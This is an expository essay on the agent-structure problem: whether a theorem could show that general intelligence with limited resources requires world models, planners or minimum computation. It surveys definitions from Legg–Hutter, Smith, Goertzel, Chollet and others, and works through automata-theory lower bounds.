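# Can it be proved that general intelligence requires particular internal structures and a minimum of computation?

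## What such a theorem would say, and a small one that is already proved

In artificial intelligence research, general intelligence usually means the ability to perform well at many tasks in many environments. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't specify how a system produces it. The system might plan using a model of its surroundings, rely on a vast stock of reflexes, or use some method that nobody has named yet.

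Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, want to prove that any sufficiently intelligent system with limited computing resources must contain certain parts. A companion result would give the minimum computation such a system needs. Part of the motivation is safety, because an engineer who wants to check a trained neural network's goals or plans first has to know what kind of object to look for.

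Nobody has proved the full theorem, or even written down a complete statement of it. Its shape is clear enough, though. It combines a definition of general intelligence, a level of performance, a budget and a structure:

> Under definition D of general intelligence, every system that reaches level L within resource budget B has structure S.

The definition assigns a score to a policy, the rule a system uses to turn its observations so far, and its goal if it has one, into actions. The score comes from running the policy across an environment class, the set of possible worlds used to judge performance. How much we can infer from a high score depends on how varied that class is. If it contains only mazes without loops, keeping to the left-hand wall always leads to the exit, so we learn nothing interesting about a system from its success.

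The level is the score a system must reach. The budget may limit time, memory or description length (the number of bits in the program that carries out the policy). Without some budget, a theorem is unlikely, because a lookup table that stores one answer for every possible history of observations can copy any behaviour over a finite time. The structure is a property of how the system produces its behaviour, such as having a planner or a world model (information inside the system that can be used to predict the effects of actions).

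### Who has asked for it

Ben Goertzel, a longtime theorist and builder of general AI systems, came close to this form in his book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993). The book describes a "master network", a self-organising web of programs for induction, analogy, deduction, memory, perception and movement. Its main theorem is that for any computable set of patterns and any degree of general intelligence, some master network reaches that degree. This makes the network a sufficient condition for intelligence. Researchers now want to prove a necessary condition, one that every intelligent system meets, and the book offers only hypotheses about that.

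The result also holds with much less structure. A follow-up theorem in the same chapter drops analogy and deduction altogether and uses random search for perception and induction. Goertzel recognized that his theorems give no figure for how large the network has to be. He conjectured that the stripped-down versions would be physically impossible for rich enough sets of patterns. On that view, the full network becomes necessary only when limited resources rule out the alternatives, and he had no way to bound those resources.

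Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, asked whether any principles apply to every system that achieves advanced general intelligence with feasible resources. His candidate was "cognitive synergy", in which separate learning mechanisms handle separate kinds of memory and each can help the others when the number of possibilities grows too large. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, defended perfect probabilistic reasoning as the ideal that finite minds approximate. Goertzel replied that no theorem identifies the best way to reason about uncertain knowledge when computational resources are extremely restricted. The usual arguments for probability theory assume there is no such restriction. For example, one of Cox's axioms requires every route to a conclusion to yield the same estimate,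 and Goertzel thought only a mind with unlimited computing power could satisfy this.

Goertzel's most definite proposal is that the structure of a mind corresponds to the structure of its world. His 2011 blog post, *mind world correspondence principle*, says roughly that if a mind works intelligently toward certain goals in a certain world, then some mapping takes goal-directed sequences of world-states to sequences of mind-states, and takes a sequence made of two parts to a sequence made of the two corresponding parts. A world full of hierarchies would therefore produce hierarchical minds. One commenter wondered whether, instead, a hierarchical cortex makes people see hierarchy everywhere. In *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, Goertzel (2013) held that the principle heavily constrains the structure of any system that achieves its goals efficiently.

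In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe (2017) restated the principle to say that the internal dynamics of a system with limited resources must display many of the same high-level patterns as its environment. They argue for this but don't prove it, and they don't quantify "many" or "limited". In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) conceded that nobody yet had a theory that could guide the design of general AI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft.

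The agent-foundations version of the question goes back to a short 2019 post in which Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the field, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not think the question was well specified. The answer is trivially yes if agent-like behaviour is defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, so the difficulty is to find definitions that make the implication both true and informative. He was also willing to count an architecture that lies in a system's causal history rather than in the system itself. For example, a wasp that follows a fixed routine may owe its competence to evolution's search without doing any search itself.

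*Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, turned the question into a research programme. A selection theorem describes what kind of system survives selection for good performance in a broad class of environments, whether the selection is by evolution, neural network training or a market. Wentworth hopes for theorems that establish which data structures can represent a system's goals and world model, how these components connect, and how they relate to the physical material they are made of. His existing examples include the coherence theorems, which imply that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility when no other strategy dominates its own.

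In a review of Wentworth's post, a reader called DragonGod compared the hoped-for theorems to lower bounds in computer science, which are proofs that no system can do a task with less than a stated amount of some resource. The reviewer's example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Each comparison has two outcomes, so a procedure that makes at most h comparisons can end in at most 2^h ways. It needs a different ending for each of the n! orders in which n items might arrive, so h must be at least log₂(n!). For ten items, that means at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever the program or hardware. Any method that works gives an upper bound, and the one from merge sort is close to the lower bound.

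The sorting proof assumes only that the procedure finds the order by comparing items. DragonGod worried that assuming a system is an "agent" might be a much stronger assumption. Base language models, which learn only to predict text, do not fit the usual picture of an agent, so a theorem about agents might not apply to the systems that matter.

Wentworth described his own, more specific target in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a full proof. The theorem would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or optimisation power grows. Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and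 otherwise exchanges only noise with the rest of the system. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not count, so the coherence theorems he had listed a year earlier do not qualify.

In the comments, Alex Flint proposed counterexamples to the claim. One was a pathogen released into a large population, which steers its hosts toward coughing without modeling anything. The reply was that this steering is not robust, because immune systems and vaccines adapt to a pathogen that stays the same.

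Another of Flint's constructions is harder to dismiss. It replaces a system that first builds a world model and then plans with it. The new system begins with an arbitrary plan, samples many candidate world models, and adjusts the plan slightly for each, giving more weight to models that score better. In the long run this should arrive at the same plan, yet no model of the system's overall beliefs exists in memory. Flint noted that the second system generally needs more computation, and that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. That would be a theorem of the four-part kind, in which the limit on computation forces the structure.

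### The statement in symbols

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Alex Altair's research group, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". In 2024 Altair wrote as much of it in symbols as he could.

Time runs in steps. At each step the environment sends the policy π an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Run π for t steps in every environment of the class and combine the outcomes into a single measure of performance. Let δ be the permitted shortfall from ideal performance and n the permitted description length, and collect the policies that qualify:

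> POL(t, δ, n) is the set of policies π that have description length at most n and that, after t steps, fall short of the ideal by at most δ.

Now let struct(π) be the degree of agent structure in π. It is 1 for an ideal agent, which in Altair's working picture has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values, and presumably 0 for a lookup table. The result he wants is a function ε such that

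> struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n) for every π in POL(t, δ, n).

One could then use a neural network's parameter count, running time and performance to calculate the minimum agent structure it must have. The inequality alone is trivial, because ε = 1 always satisfies it. It would be informative if ε fell toward 0 as t grows and δ shrinks. Altair does not assume that this happens. Some family of policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and he would find a proof of that just as exciting. He also notes that n must stay large enough to admit at least one true agent. Otherwise there may be no policies that perform well enough to qualify, which would make the claim vacuously true.

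Altair says this is not yet a conjecture. A conjecture is true or false, and for most of the terms he has specified only the kind of input and output, not a definition. The worst gap is struct, because there is no accepted scale for how much of an agent a program is, whereas a performance measure can be borrowed from existing theory.

### A machine that stores k bits

For a small enough task, one can fill in all four parts and prove the result. A machine reads k bits, one at a time. It then receives a number i between 1 and k and must output the i-th bit. On any other input, such as a number that arrives before all k bits have been read, it outputs a blank. Its only memory is its internal state.

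If the machine may never make a mistake, it must be in a different state after the last bit for each of the 2^k possible strings. If two strings led to the same state, one could ask for the bit at a position where they differ, and the machine would give the same answer for both strings and be wrong for one of them. For k = 20, it therefore needs 1,048,576 states, or 20 bits of memory. A machine that stores the string as it arrives needs no more than that when the question is asked, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

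In the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result of automata theory from the 1950s, the same argument yields a structure. Two input histories are equivalent if the required outputs agree under every possible continuation. We can build a machine M* with one state for each class of equivalent histories, because adding the same symbol to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent.

Now take any deterministic machine M that does the task. If two histories bring M to the same state, M will respond identically to any inputs that follow, and since M is correct, the two histories must be equivalent. So each reachable state of M corresponds to exactly one class of histories, and sending each state to its class gives a map from the reachable states of M onto the states of M*. Feeding a symbol to M and then applying the map gives the same state of M* as applying the map and then feeding the symbol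 to M*.

This sets a minimum number of states, since M has at least as many reachable states as M*. It also constrains M's structure, because merging the reachable states that give the same outputs for all future inputs turns M into M*. A machine with the minimum number of states is M* with the states renamed. For the k-bit task, M* has 2^(k+1) + 2 states, one for each string of up to k bits and three for what follows (answer 0, answer 1, and a blank from then on).

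Here no two strings of bits fall into the same class, so M* is little more than a lookup table itself. The structure is clearer in a task where the machine reports, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The strings then fall into only two classes, odd and even, so M* has two states. A machine that keeps a separate state for every string it could have read still maps onto this two-state machine.

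The map goes from the machine's states to classes of histories, but it has the property Goertzel wanted, that a sequence in two parts corresponds to a path in two parts. Related modern theorems are more ambitious. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which follows Wentworth's approach, proves that agents with low average regret (loss compared with the best possible choice) on suitable prediction tasks must have memory that distinguishes the histories those tasks distinguish.

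If the string is random and the machine may make mistakes but must answer each question correctly with probability p, it needs at least (1 − H(p))k bits of memory, even if it can toss coins. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

*Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives the intuition. Each bit of a random string starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the memory allows that bit to be guessed correctly with probability p, at most H(p) bits of uncertainty remain, so the memory holds at least 1 − H(p) bits of information about it. The k bits are independent, so these amounts add up, and m bits of memory cannot hold more than m bits of information. For p = 0.9, H(p) is about 0.469, so twenty bits need at least 0.531 × 20 ≈ 10.6 bits of memory, or about 1,570 states instead of a million.

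The bound is nearly the best possible for long strings. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* describes a method that comes close to it, using a list of codewords chosen so that every string agrees with some codeword in slightly more than a fraction p of its positions. The machine stores only which codeword that is. This gives the required accuracy on average over positions but might fail badly at one of them, so the method first scrambles the string with a random shift and reordering, which spreads the errors evenly. Lin and de Wolf (2025), in *Getting almost all the bits from a quantum random access code*, give the memory that is enough as (1 − H(p))k plus a term that grows only like the logarithm of k. They also credit Nayak with proving in 1999 that the lower bound holds for quantum memory as well.

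If the machine needs 90% only on average over the twenty questions, the structural requirement weakens more than the lower bound on memory. The machine can then store any sixteen of the bits and guess the other four, for an expected score of (16 + 2)/20. Two machines built this way can store different bits, so that neither maps onto the other, and for each of the twenty bits some acceptable machine ignores it completely. The lower bound applies to all of these machines, but they contain no common minimal machine. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) has a similar limit for agents that maximise a reward. It calculates how much information about the environment an optimal policy must contain, but makes no claim about the form that information takes.

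### Why general intelligence is harder

Every history in the k-bit task has exactly one correct output, but in most environments several actions are equally good. Two optimal policies can then behave differently and have different minimal machines, so the Myhill–Nerode argument no longer identifies a structure common to both. The task also uses independent random bits, so the information in them simply adds. Real environments have many regularities, and how much a system must store depends on which ones the environment class allows.

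The machine also doesn't control anything, because its answers don't affect its later inputs. It therefore doesn't need a plan, and the theorem shows only that it contains a record of the past. A theorem about world models has to cover the consequences of actions.

The k-bit task needs k bits of memory for perfect answers, but a program for it can be very short, because it only has to store the string and return the requested bit. The only part of the program that grows with k is the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits to write. The memory bound therefore doesn't give a comparable bound on description length, which is the quantity Altair's statement limits.

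Finally, Myhill–Nerode determines the states only up to renaming. One machine may store its twenty bits in twenty separate cells, and another may store them as a single encrypted block that it decodes to answer a question. Both have the same minimal machine, so the theorem cannot distinguish a system with separate modules, which Wentworth's version of the problem requires, from one whose parts are thoroughly mixed.

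## Choosing the definition of general intelligence and its level

The k-bit task has an obvious score, the share of questions the machine answers correctly. Researchers have proposed many scores for general intelligence, but none is the obvious choice. For a theorem, it is useful to compare them by what we can prove about a system from its high score. For some well-known definitions, we can prove almost nothing from a high score, either because a simple reflex can achieve one or because the conclusion is already part of the definition.

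### Rewards in every computable environment

The best-known formal definition starts from an informal one, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the class E.

Here π is the policy under test. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. E contains every environment whose rule a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight,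 so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Simple environments get most of the weight, so a policy that favors simple explanations tends to do well.

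The measure has much of what the theorem requires. Unlike the k-bit task, it covers environments that respond to actions, and it places no restriction on how a policy works internally. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that two agents that act identically get the same Υ even if one of them needs infinitely more computation. The definition therefore doesn't assume any requirements on computation or structure, which leaves them for a theorem to establish.

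One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how an environment can penalise an agent for lacking an ability. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for nothing and collect a larger reward on the way down. The rewards halve with each time step. Resting forever earns a total of 1/16, and climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that adds up the next two will climb. But a reflex that always climbs also earns 1/3, without looking ahead. To penalise this reflex, the class of environments must also contain slides that are not worth climbing, with enough weight to affect the agent's overall score.

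Complex environments contribute almost nothing to Υ. If the shortest program for chess with a good opponent is at least 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, observed that on any reference machine, all but an arbitrarily small part of a score comes from a finite number of environments. So a theorem about every policy with Υ of at least L may assume competence only in very simple environments.

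Υ is also incomputable, because no program can calculate K for every environment. But the theorem's premise requires only that Υ be at least some value, and tests in finitely many environments can establish this. Any program found for an environment sets an upper limit on K, and so a lower limit on the environment's weight. Untested environments cannot reduce Υ, because rewards are never negative.

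Lookup tables are a more serious problem for a structure theorem because they score well. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a computable policy built on a lookup table can come within any margin ε > 0 of any policy's score. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight. The table stores the policy's actions for the first k steps, with k large enough that everything after step k counts for less than ε. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, 90 steps are enough for ε = 0.01. With two possible inputs per step, the table has 2^90 − 1 entries, or about 10^27, and only a limit on computing resources can exclude it.

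### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Kolmogorov complexity K depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. If machine B can simulate machine A using a c-bit program, switching from A to B raises K by at most c bits. This hardly matters for the complexity of long strings. But Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a c-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c. Because this factor can differ between environments, switching machines can reverse the ranking of two agents.

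Take two agents and an ordinary reference machine U. The first agent is a capable learner whose first action happens to be "right". The second presses "left" forever. Suppose the learner scores 0.6 on U and the button-presser scores 0.2. Let μ be the environment that pays a reward of 1 if the first action is "left", and otherwise never pays anything. Now build a second machine U′, following a construction of Hibbard's:

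- The one-bit program "1" computes μ.
- Ten 0s followed by a program p make U′ run p exactly as U would.
- Any other program runs forever without producing an environment.

On U′, μ has a weight of 1/2. Every other environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than before, so that environment's weight is 1,024 times smaller. The learner earns no reward in μ and scores 0.6/1,024, or about 0.0006. The button-presser scores slightly more than 0.5.

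Neither agent has changed, and U′ is a universal computer that can run any program that U can if ten bits are added to it. Yet no policy can score more than 0.501 on U′. On U′, the button-presser would be a counterexample to the claim that every policy within 0.001 of the top score has a world model.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum. They also proved that AIXI, the policy with the highest possible score on a given machine, scores close to zero on some other machine where the maximum is close to 1.

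A natural choice of machine would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who weighted machines by how easily they imitate one another and looked for a stable distribution, but none exists. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This excludes the most contrived cases, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

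One could also drop the weights and call a policy good if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and no reward if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it does not dominate the first.

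### Classes that are too broad or too narrow

Giving every environment equal weight has a different drawback, because every agent can then get the same score. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible finite problems. Hibbard proved a version for agents. His environments are finite-state machines that never return to an earlier state during the test, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards.

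The proof pairs environments. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. For any state and action, each environment that gives a reward of 1 for that action in that state has a counterpart that gives 0 and is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell the two apart until it has taken the action, so it is equally likely to take it in both. The state never recurs, so the agent cannot use what it learns about it. Over the whole class, the agent therefore receives 0 and 1 equally often at every step, and its score is 1/2. A theorem about agents that score at least L would cover every agent if L is 1/2 or less, and none if L is higher.

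In such a class, the past carries no information about the future. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must favour environments in which agents can learn from experience. He suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating the score.

Narrow classes have the opposite problem, because a trick can succeed in them. In a maze of n corridors without loops, a walker that follows the left-hand wall goes through each corridor at most once in each direction, so it reaches the exit after walking at most 2n corridors. It needs no map, plan or record of where it has been. If the maze has loops and the goal is in the middle, the same walker may circle the goal forever.

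The level matters as much as the class. Suppose each maze is a chain of k identical-looking forks, each with a dead end hidden on one side, and the walker goes through the same maze twice. If only escapes count, following the left wall earns a perfect score. If the walker must make no wrong turn on the second run, following the left wall works in only one of the 2^k possible mazes, the one where left is always correct.

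A deterministic walker that always passes this stricter test needs at least k bits of memory because, as in the k-bit task, each of the 2^k possible mazes must leave it in a different state after the first run. Both tests use the same mazes, but only the stricter level lets us prove anything about what is inside the walker.

### Matching every competitor

The mathematician Warren Smith defined intelligence by comparing entities' scores on tests, without assigning weights to environments. In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006), each test consists of two programs. The problem generator uses random bits to produce an endless series of problems, each with secret data that the entity under test never sees. The solution checker computes a score from the problem, the secret data and the entity's answer. Both programs must run in polynomial time, which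 means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of their input, so answers must be easy to mark even when the problems are hard to solve. Smith's examples include finding a factor of 9797 and an escape route from a maze. One entity is more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test and better on some.

No entity can get full marks on every test. For example, a test can require an N-bit answer to problem N and award a point only if the answer matches N fresh coin tosses. The expected total over an infinite test is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, although the number of available points is unlimited. Smith therefore compares an entity with its competitors rather than with a perfect score. His main theorem is that a "uniformly asymptotically competitive intelligence" exists. On every test, this program's expected total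 eventually keeps up with that of any given polynomial-time competitor, while using at most a constant factor more time.

The proof describes how to build a program that goes through all polynomial-time programs one by one. It considers only programs with a built-in step counter that stops them at a set limit, which ensures that each candidate runs in polynomial time. It estimates how each candidate would have scored on all the problems so far and uses the one with the highest estimated score to answer the next problem. Half of its computing time goes to running that candidate and half to the search. Any given candidate is eventually included in the search, and from then on the program uses either that candidate or one at least as good.

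The search takes time roughly proportional to 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the competitor's code in bits, so finding a competitor only 1,000 bits long could take around 10^301 steps. Smith argues that no method can do much better in the worst case, because a fast way to find the best program would also find the secret key of a cipher similar to AES, a widely used encryption standard. This is a conditional lower bound, a minimum amount of computation that is required if an unproved assumption about hard problems is true. Smith conceded in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), the longer version of the paper, that the obvious implementations are useless in practice.

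The definition therefore supports an existence theorem and a statement about the amount of computation needed, but it does little to show that intelligence requires particular internal structures. Smith's program contains a search and a list of candidate programs, but other programs might do equally well without them. Smith states that any two such intelligences can simulate each other with little slowdown, but his definition guarantees only that each eventually matches the other's scores, which two programs can do while working quite differently. Because the definition counts only long-run performance, a system could also give nonsense answers to its first billion problems and still qualify, as Smith's own program might.

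### Definitions that already include cost or structure

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang includes in his definition of intelligence the requirement that a system work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its hardware is finite, new information may conflict with its existing knowledge, and a new goal may arrive at any time with any deadline. Legg and Hutter had objected to definitions of this kind. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make us think it more intelligent than the human. Wang replied that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and do not necessarily become more like them as their resources grow.

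Wang's reply is close to the main hope behind the theorem, that limited resources force a system to have structure it could otherwise do without. But Legg and Hutter's approach is better for proving this, because it keeps the resource budget separate from the definition, so one can vary the budget and ask when the structure becomes necessary. If the limit were part of the definition, the claim that every general intelligence copes with limited resources would be true by definition.

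Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed one measure without resources and one with them. The first is pragmatic general intelligence:

> Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T.

The function ν weights each environment, and γ weights each goal in that environment. τ is 1 if the length of T suits the goal and 0 otherwise, and V is the agent's expected reward for pursuing g during T. The weights no longer have to come from Kolmogorov complexity, so they can favor the environments and goals that people care about. The definition makes the choice of weights explicit, but it doesn't settle what they should be. For example, a wall-follower gets the top score if ν puts all its weight on mazes without loops and the only goal is to escape.

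The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides each term by Q, the amount of computing resources used, and averages over Q if it varies. This can favour nearly useless systems. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 1,000 units of resources scores 0.0009, while one that achieves 0.01 with a single unit scores 0.01, about eleven times as much. If achievement runs from 0 to 1 and Q is fixed, an agent with a score of at least s uses at most 1/s units. This limit follows from arithmetic alone, and it is a maximum, whereas the theorem needs a minimum. Goertzel later mentioned treating performance and resource use as separate objectives, which suits the theorem better.

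In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its priors (what it has before it starts learning), its experience and how far it has to generalise. He counts priors and experience because unlimited amounts of either can produce high skill at any number of tasks with little ability to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) paraphrases the measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors required. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency.

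Chollet's approach keeps lookup tables from scoring high, but scoring a system requires knowing what its designers put into it. Two systems that behave identically can get different scores if one started with the answers and the other worked them out. The claim that high scorers are not lookup tables is therefore close to an assumption.

The formal version of Chollet's measure also depends on the reference machine because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, as the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025). Experience is easier to use in a theorem than priors are, because an observer can count a system's trials without looking inside it. The required level could then be a certain skill reached within a certain number of trials.

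In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) tried to avoid both incomputability and the choice of machine by replacing short descriptions with "weak" rules, meaning rules that apply in many cases. The rules of chess, for example, are weaker than a record of one game because they cover every game. The weakness of a set of rules indicates how many tasks a system can complete with it. If the system has only finitely many basic rules to combine, a computer can find the weakest set that fits the system's experience. Bennett proved that, in his framework, maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence, and that minimising description length is not necessary.

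Unlike Smith's result, this theorem is about what an intelligent system must do. But Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to complete a wide range of tasks, and weakness is roughly a count of those tasks, so the definition already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem also concerns which rules a learner selects and does not divide the learner into parts such as a model and a planner. Bennett considers the measure objective because no interpreter stands between the agent and its world. But the count still depends on which basic rules describe that world, so some of the arbitrariness may have moved from the interpreter to those rules.

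### Checklists of human abilities

A checklist avoids most of these technical problems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates this one highly because it builds on a century of test construction and specifies whom the machine has to match.

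Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gives little basis for a proof, though, because it describes a large collection of tasks that people can assess by hand and does not specify a class of environments with stated probabilities. The requirements one can derive from it are small. For example, a system that can repeat any seven-digit number needs at least 24 bits of memory (log₂(10⁷), rounded up), far less than any modern computer has. Long-term memory storage is already one of the ten abilities, so a theorem that full marks require long-term memory would add little to the test.

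A total score below 100% does not guarantee any particular ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a system can score 90% with 0% in one of the ten areas. GPT-5 scored 57% overall with 0% for long-term memory storage. The same weakness in averages helped the machine that stored sixteen of twenty bits and guessed the rest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough. A theorem about planning would need to settle that, because a system that only answers questions may never have to pursue a goal.

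### What a usable definition must provide

A definition of general intelligence should score only a system's behaviour and treat memory, computation and description length as part of a resource budget. Otherwise, a proof that intelligence requires a particular structure or amount of computation can simply restate an assumption in the definition. The score can take into account how many trials a system needs, which rewards learning without specifying how the system learns.

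The environment class must have enough regularity for experience to be useful, and enough variety that no fixed reflex or simple rule succeeds in every environment. It must also exclude pairs of environments that require opposite actions before the agent can tell them apart. For example, no policy can succeed both in an environment that rewards only "left" on the first step and in one that rewards only "right". If the class has weights, we should state which choices of weights the theorem covers, since we learn little about intelligence from a result that holds only for one unexplained reference machine.

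Requiring a level of performance for each environment or goal is safer than requiring an average, because a system then cannot make up for failure on one task with success on another. Some policy within the budget must be able to reach the level, or the theorem is vacuous. The level should also apply after a finite time, and it should be possible to check, at least approximately, that a real system reaches it. One way to meet these conditions is to fix a single environment and bound the agent's failure rate δ for every goal up to a limited depth. Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance.

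## Saying what counts as internal structure, and ruling out lookup tables

Altair's inequality needs a measure of how much agent structure a program has. A score for behaviour can't provide it, because two programs can earn the same score in every environment and still work differently. *Behavior versus structure*, a short web page on the agent structure problem, explains the difference using computability theory. A function is a set of inputs paired with outputs, and an algorithm is one way of producing those outputs. So x + x and 2x are the same function but different algorithms, as are quicksort and bubblesort. Running time and program length are properties of algorithms. A function can have a minimum running time across all the algorithms that compute it, but no maximum, since one can always write a slower algorithm.

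The distinction matters for safety because tests cover only some inputs. What a system does on all the others depends on its structure.

### Information, states and parts

A lift serves floors 0 to 3, and its controller can press button A, press button B or open the doors. One button moves the lift up a floor and the other moves it down. At each step the controller receives the current floor and the requested floor, so there are 16 possible inputs. In four of them the two floors match, and the controller should open the doors. In the other twelve it should press the button that moves the lift closer to the requested floor.

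One possible controller is a table with 16 entries. Suppose someone has never seen the lift move but knows that this controller always takes the shortest route. The entry for floor 0 and request 3 is A, so they can infer that A moves the lift up. The table therefore carries information about the effects of actions. This is an information claim, the weakest kind of claim about structure. It holds for every successful controller because it follows from behaviour alone.

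Another controller stores the fact that A adds 1 to the floor number and B subtracts 1. It calculates where each button would take the lift and presses the one that ends up closer to the request. This controller has a model, a planner and a represented goal, each in its own place. A parts claim is that every capable system is built like this. That is false for the lift, because the table makes the same 16 choices without any of these parts. But if an electrician swaps the wires of the two buttons, an engineer can repair the planning controller by changing one stored fact, whereas repairing the table means changing twelve entries.

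A mapping claim lies between the two. Suppose the controller learns the floor only once, in the morning, and afterwards receives only requests. Two floors can't share an internal state, because a request for one of them requires the controller to open the doors if the lift is there and press a button if it is on the other. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, each reachable state of any deterministic controller that never errs corresponds to exactly one floor, and pressing A on floor 1 leads to a state for floor 2. The controller's states therefore map onto the states of a model of the lift. But such a controller can still be a table. Each of its 16 rows gives an action and the next internal state, so every row combines prediction and choice, and no single place in the table represents what A does.

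Proving that an environment's rules can be recovered from an agent's choices shows that the agent contains certain information, but solving Wentworth's version of the problem requires showing that it has certain parts.

### When any object can compute anything

A mapping claim depends on a rule for interpreting internal states. If any rule is allowed, the claim is nearly trivial. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states). The philosopher John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it must match the program.

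Over four seconds, a rock's temperature drifts a little, so the rock passes through four different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. We can match these to a machine that alternates between states X and Y. If X means "r1 or r3" and Y means "r2 or r4", the rock goes through X, Y, X, Y, exactly as the machine does. With other labels, the same rock would go through four steps of a chess program.

David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also get the counterfactuals right. A machine's rules specify what it would do from every state and on every input, but the labels cover only the states the rock happened to pass through. If the rock had been slightly warmer, its state might have had no label. Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for any machine that takes no inputs. He therefore also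 required that the machine's overall state divide into components, that each component correspond to its own physical part, and that the parts affect one another in the way the computation specifies. The planning controller for the lift can pass this test because changing the part that stores the effect of A changes the controller's choices, whereas the table has no part that stores that effect.

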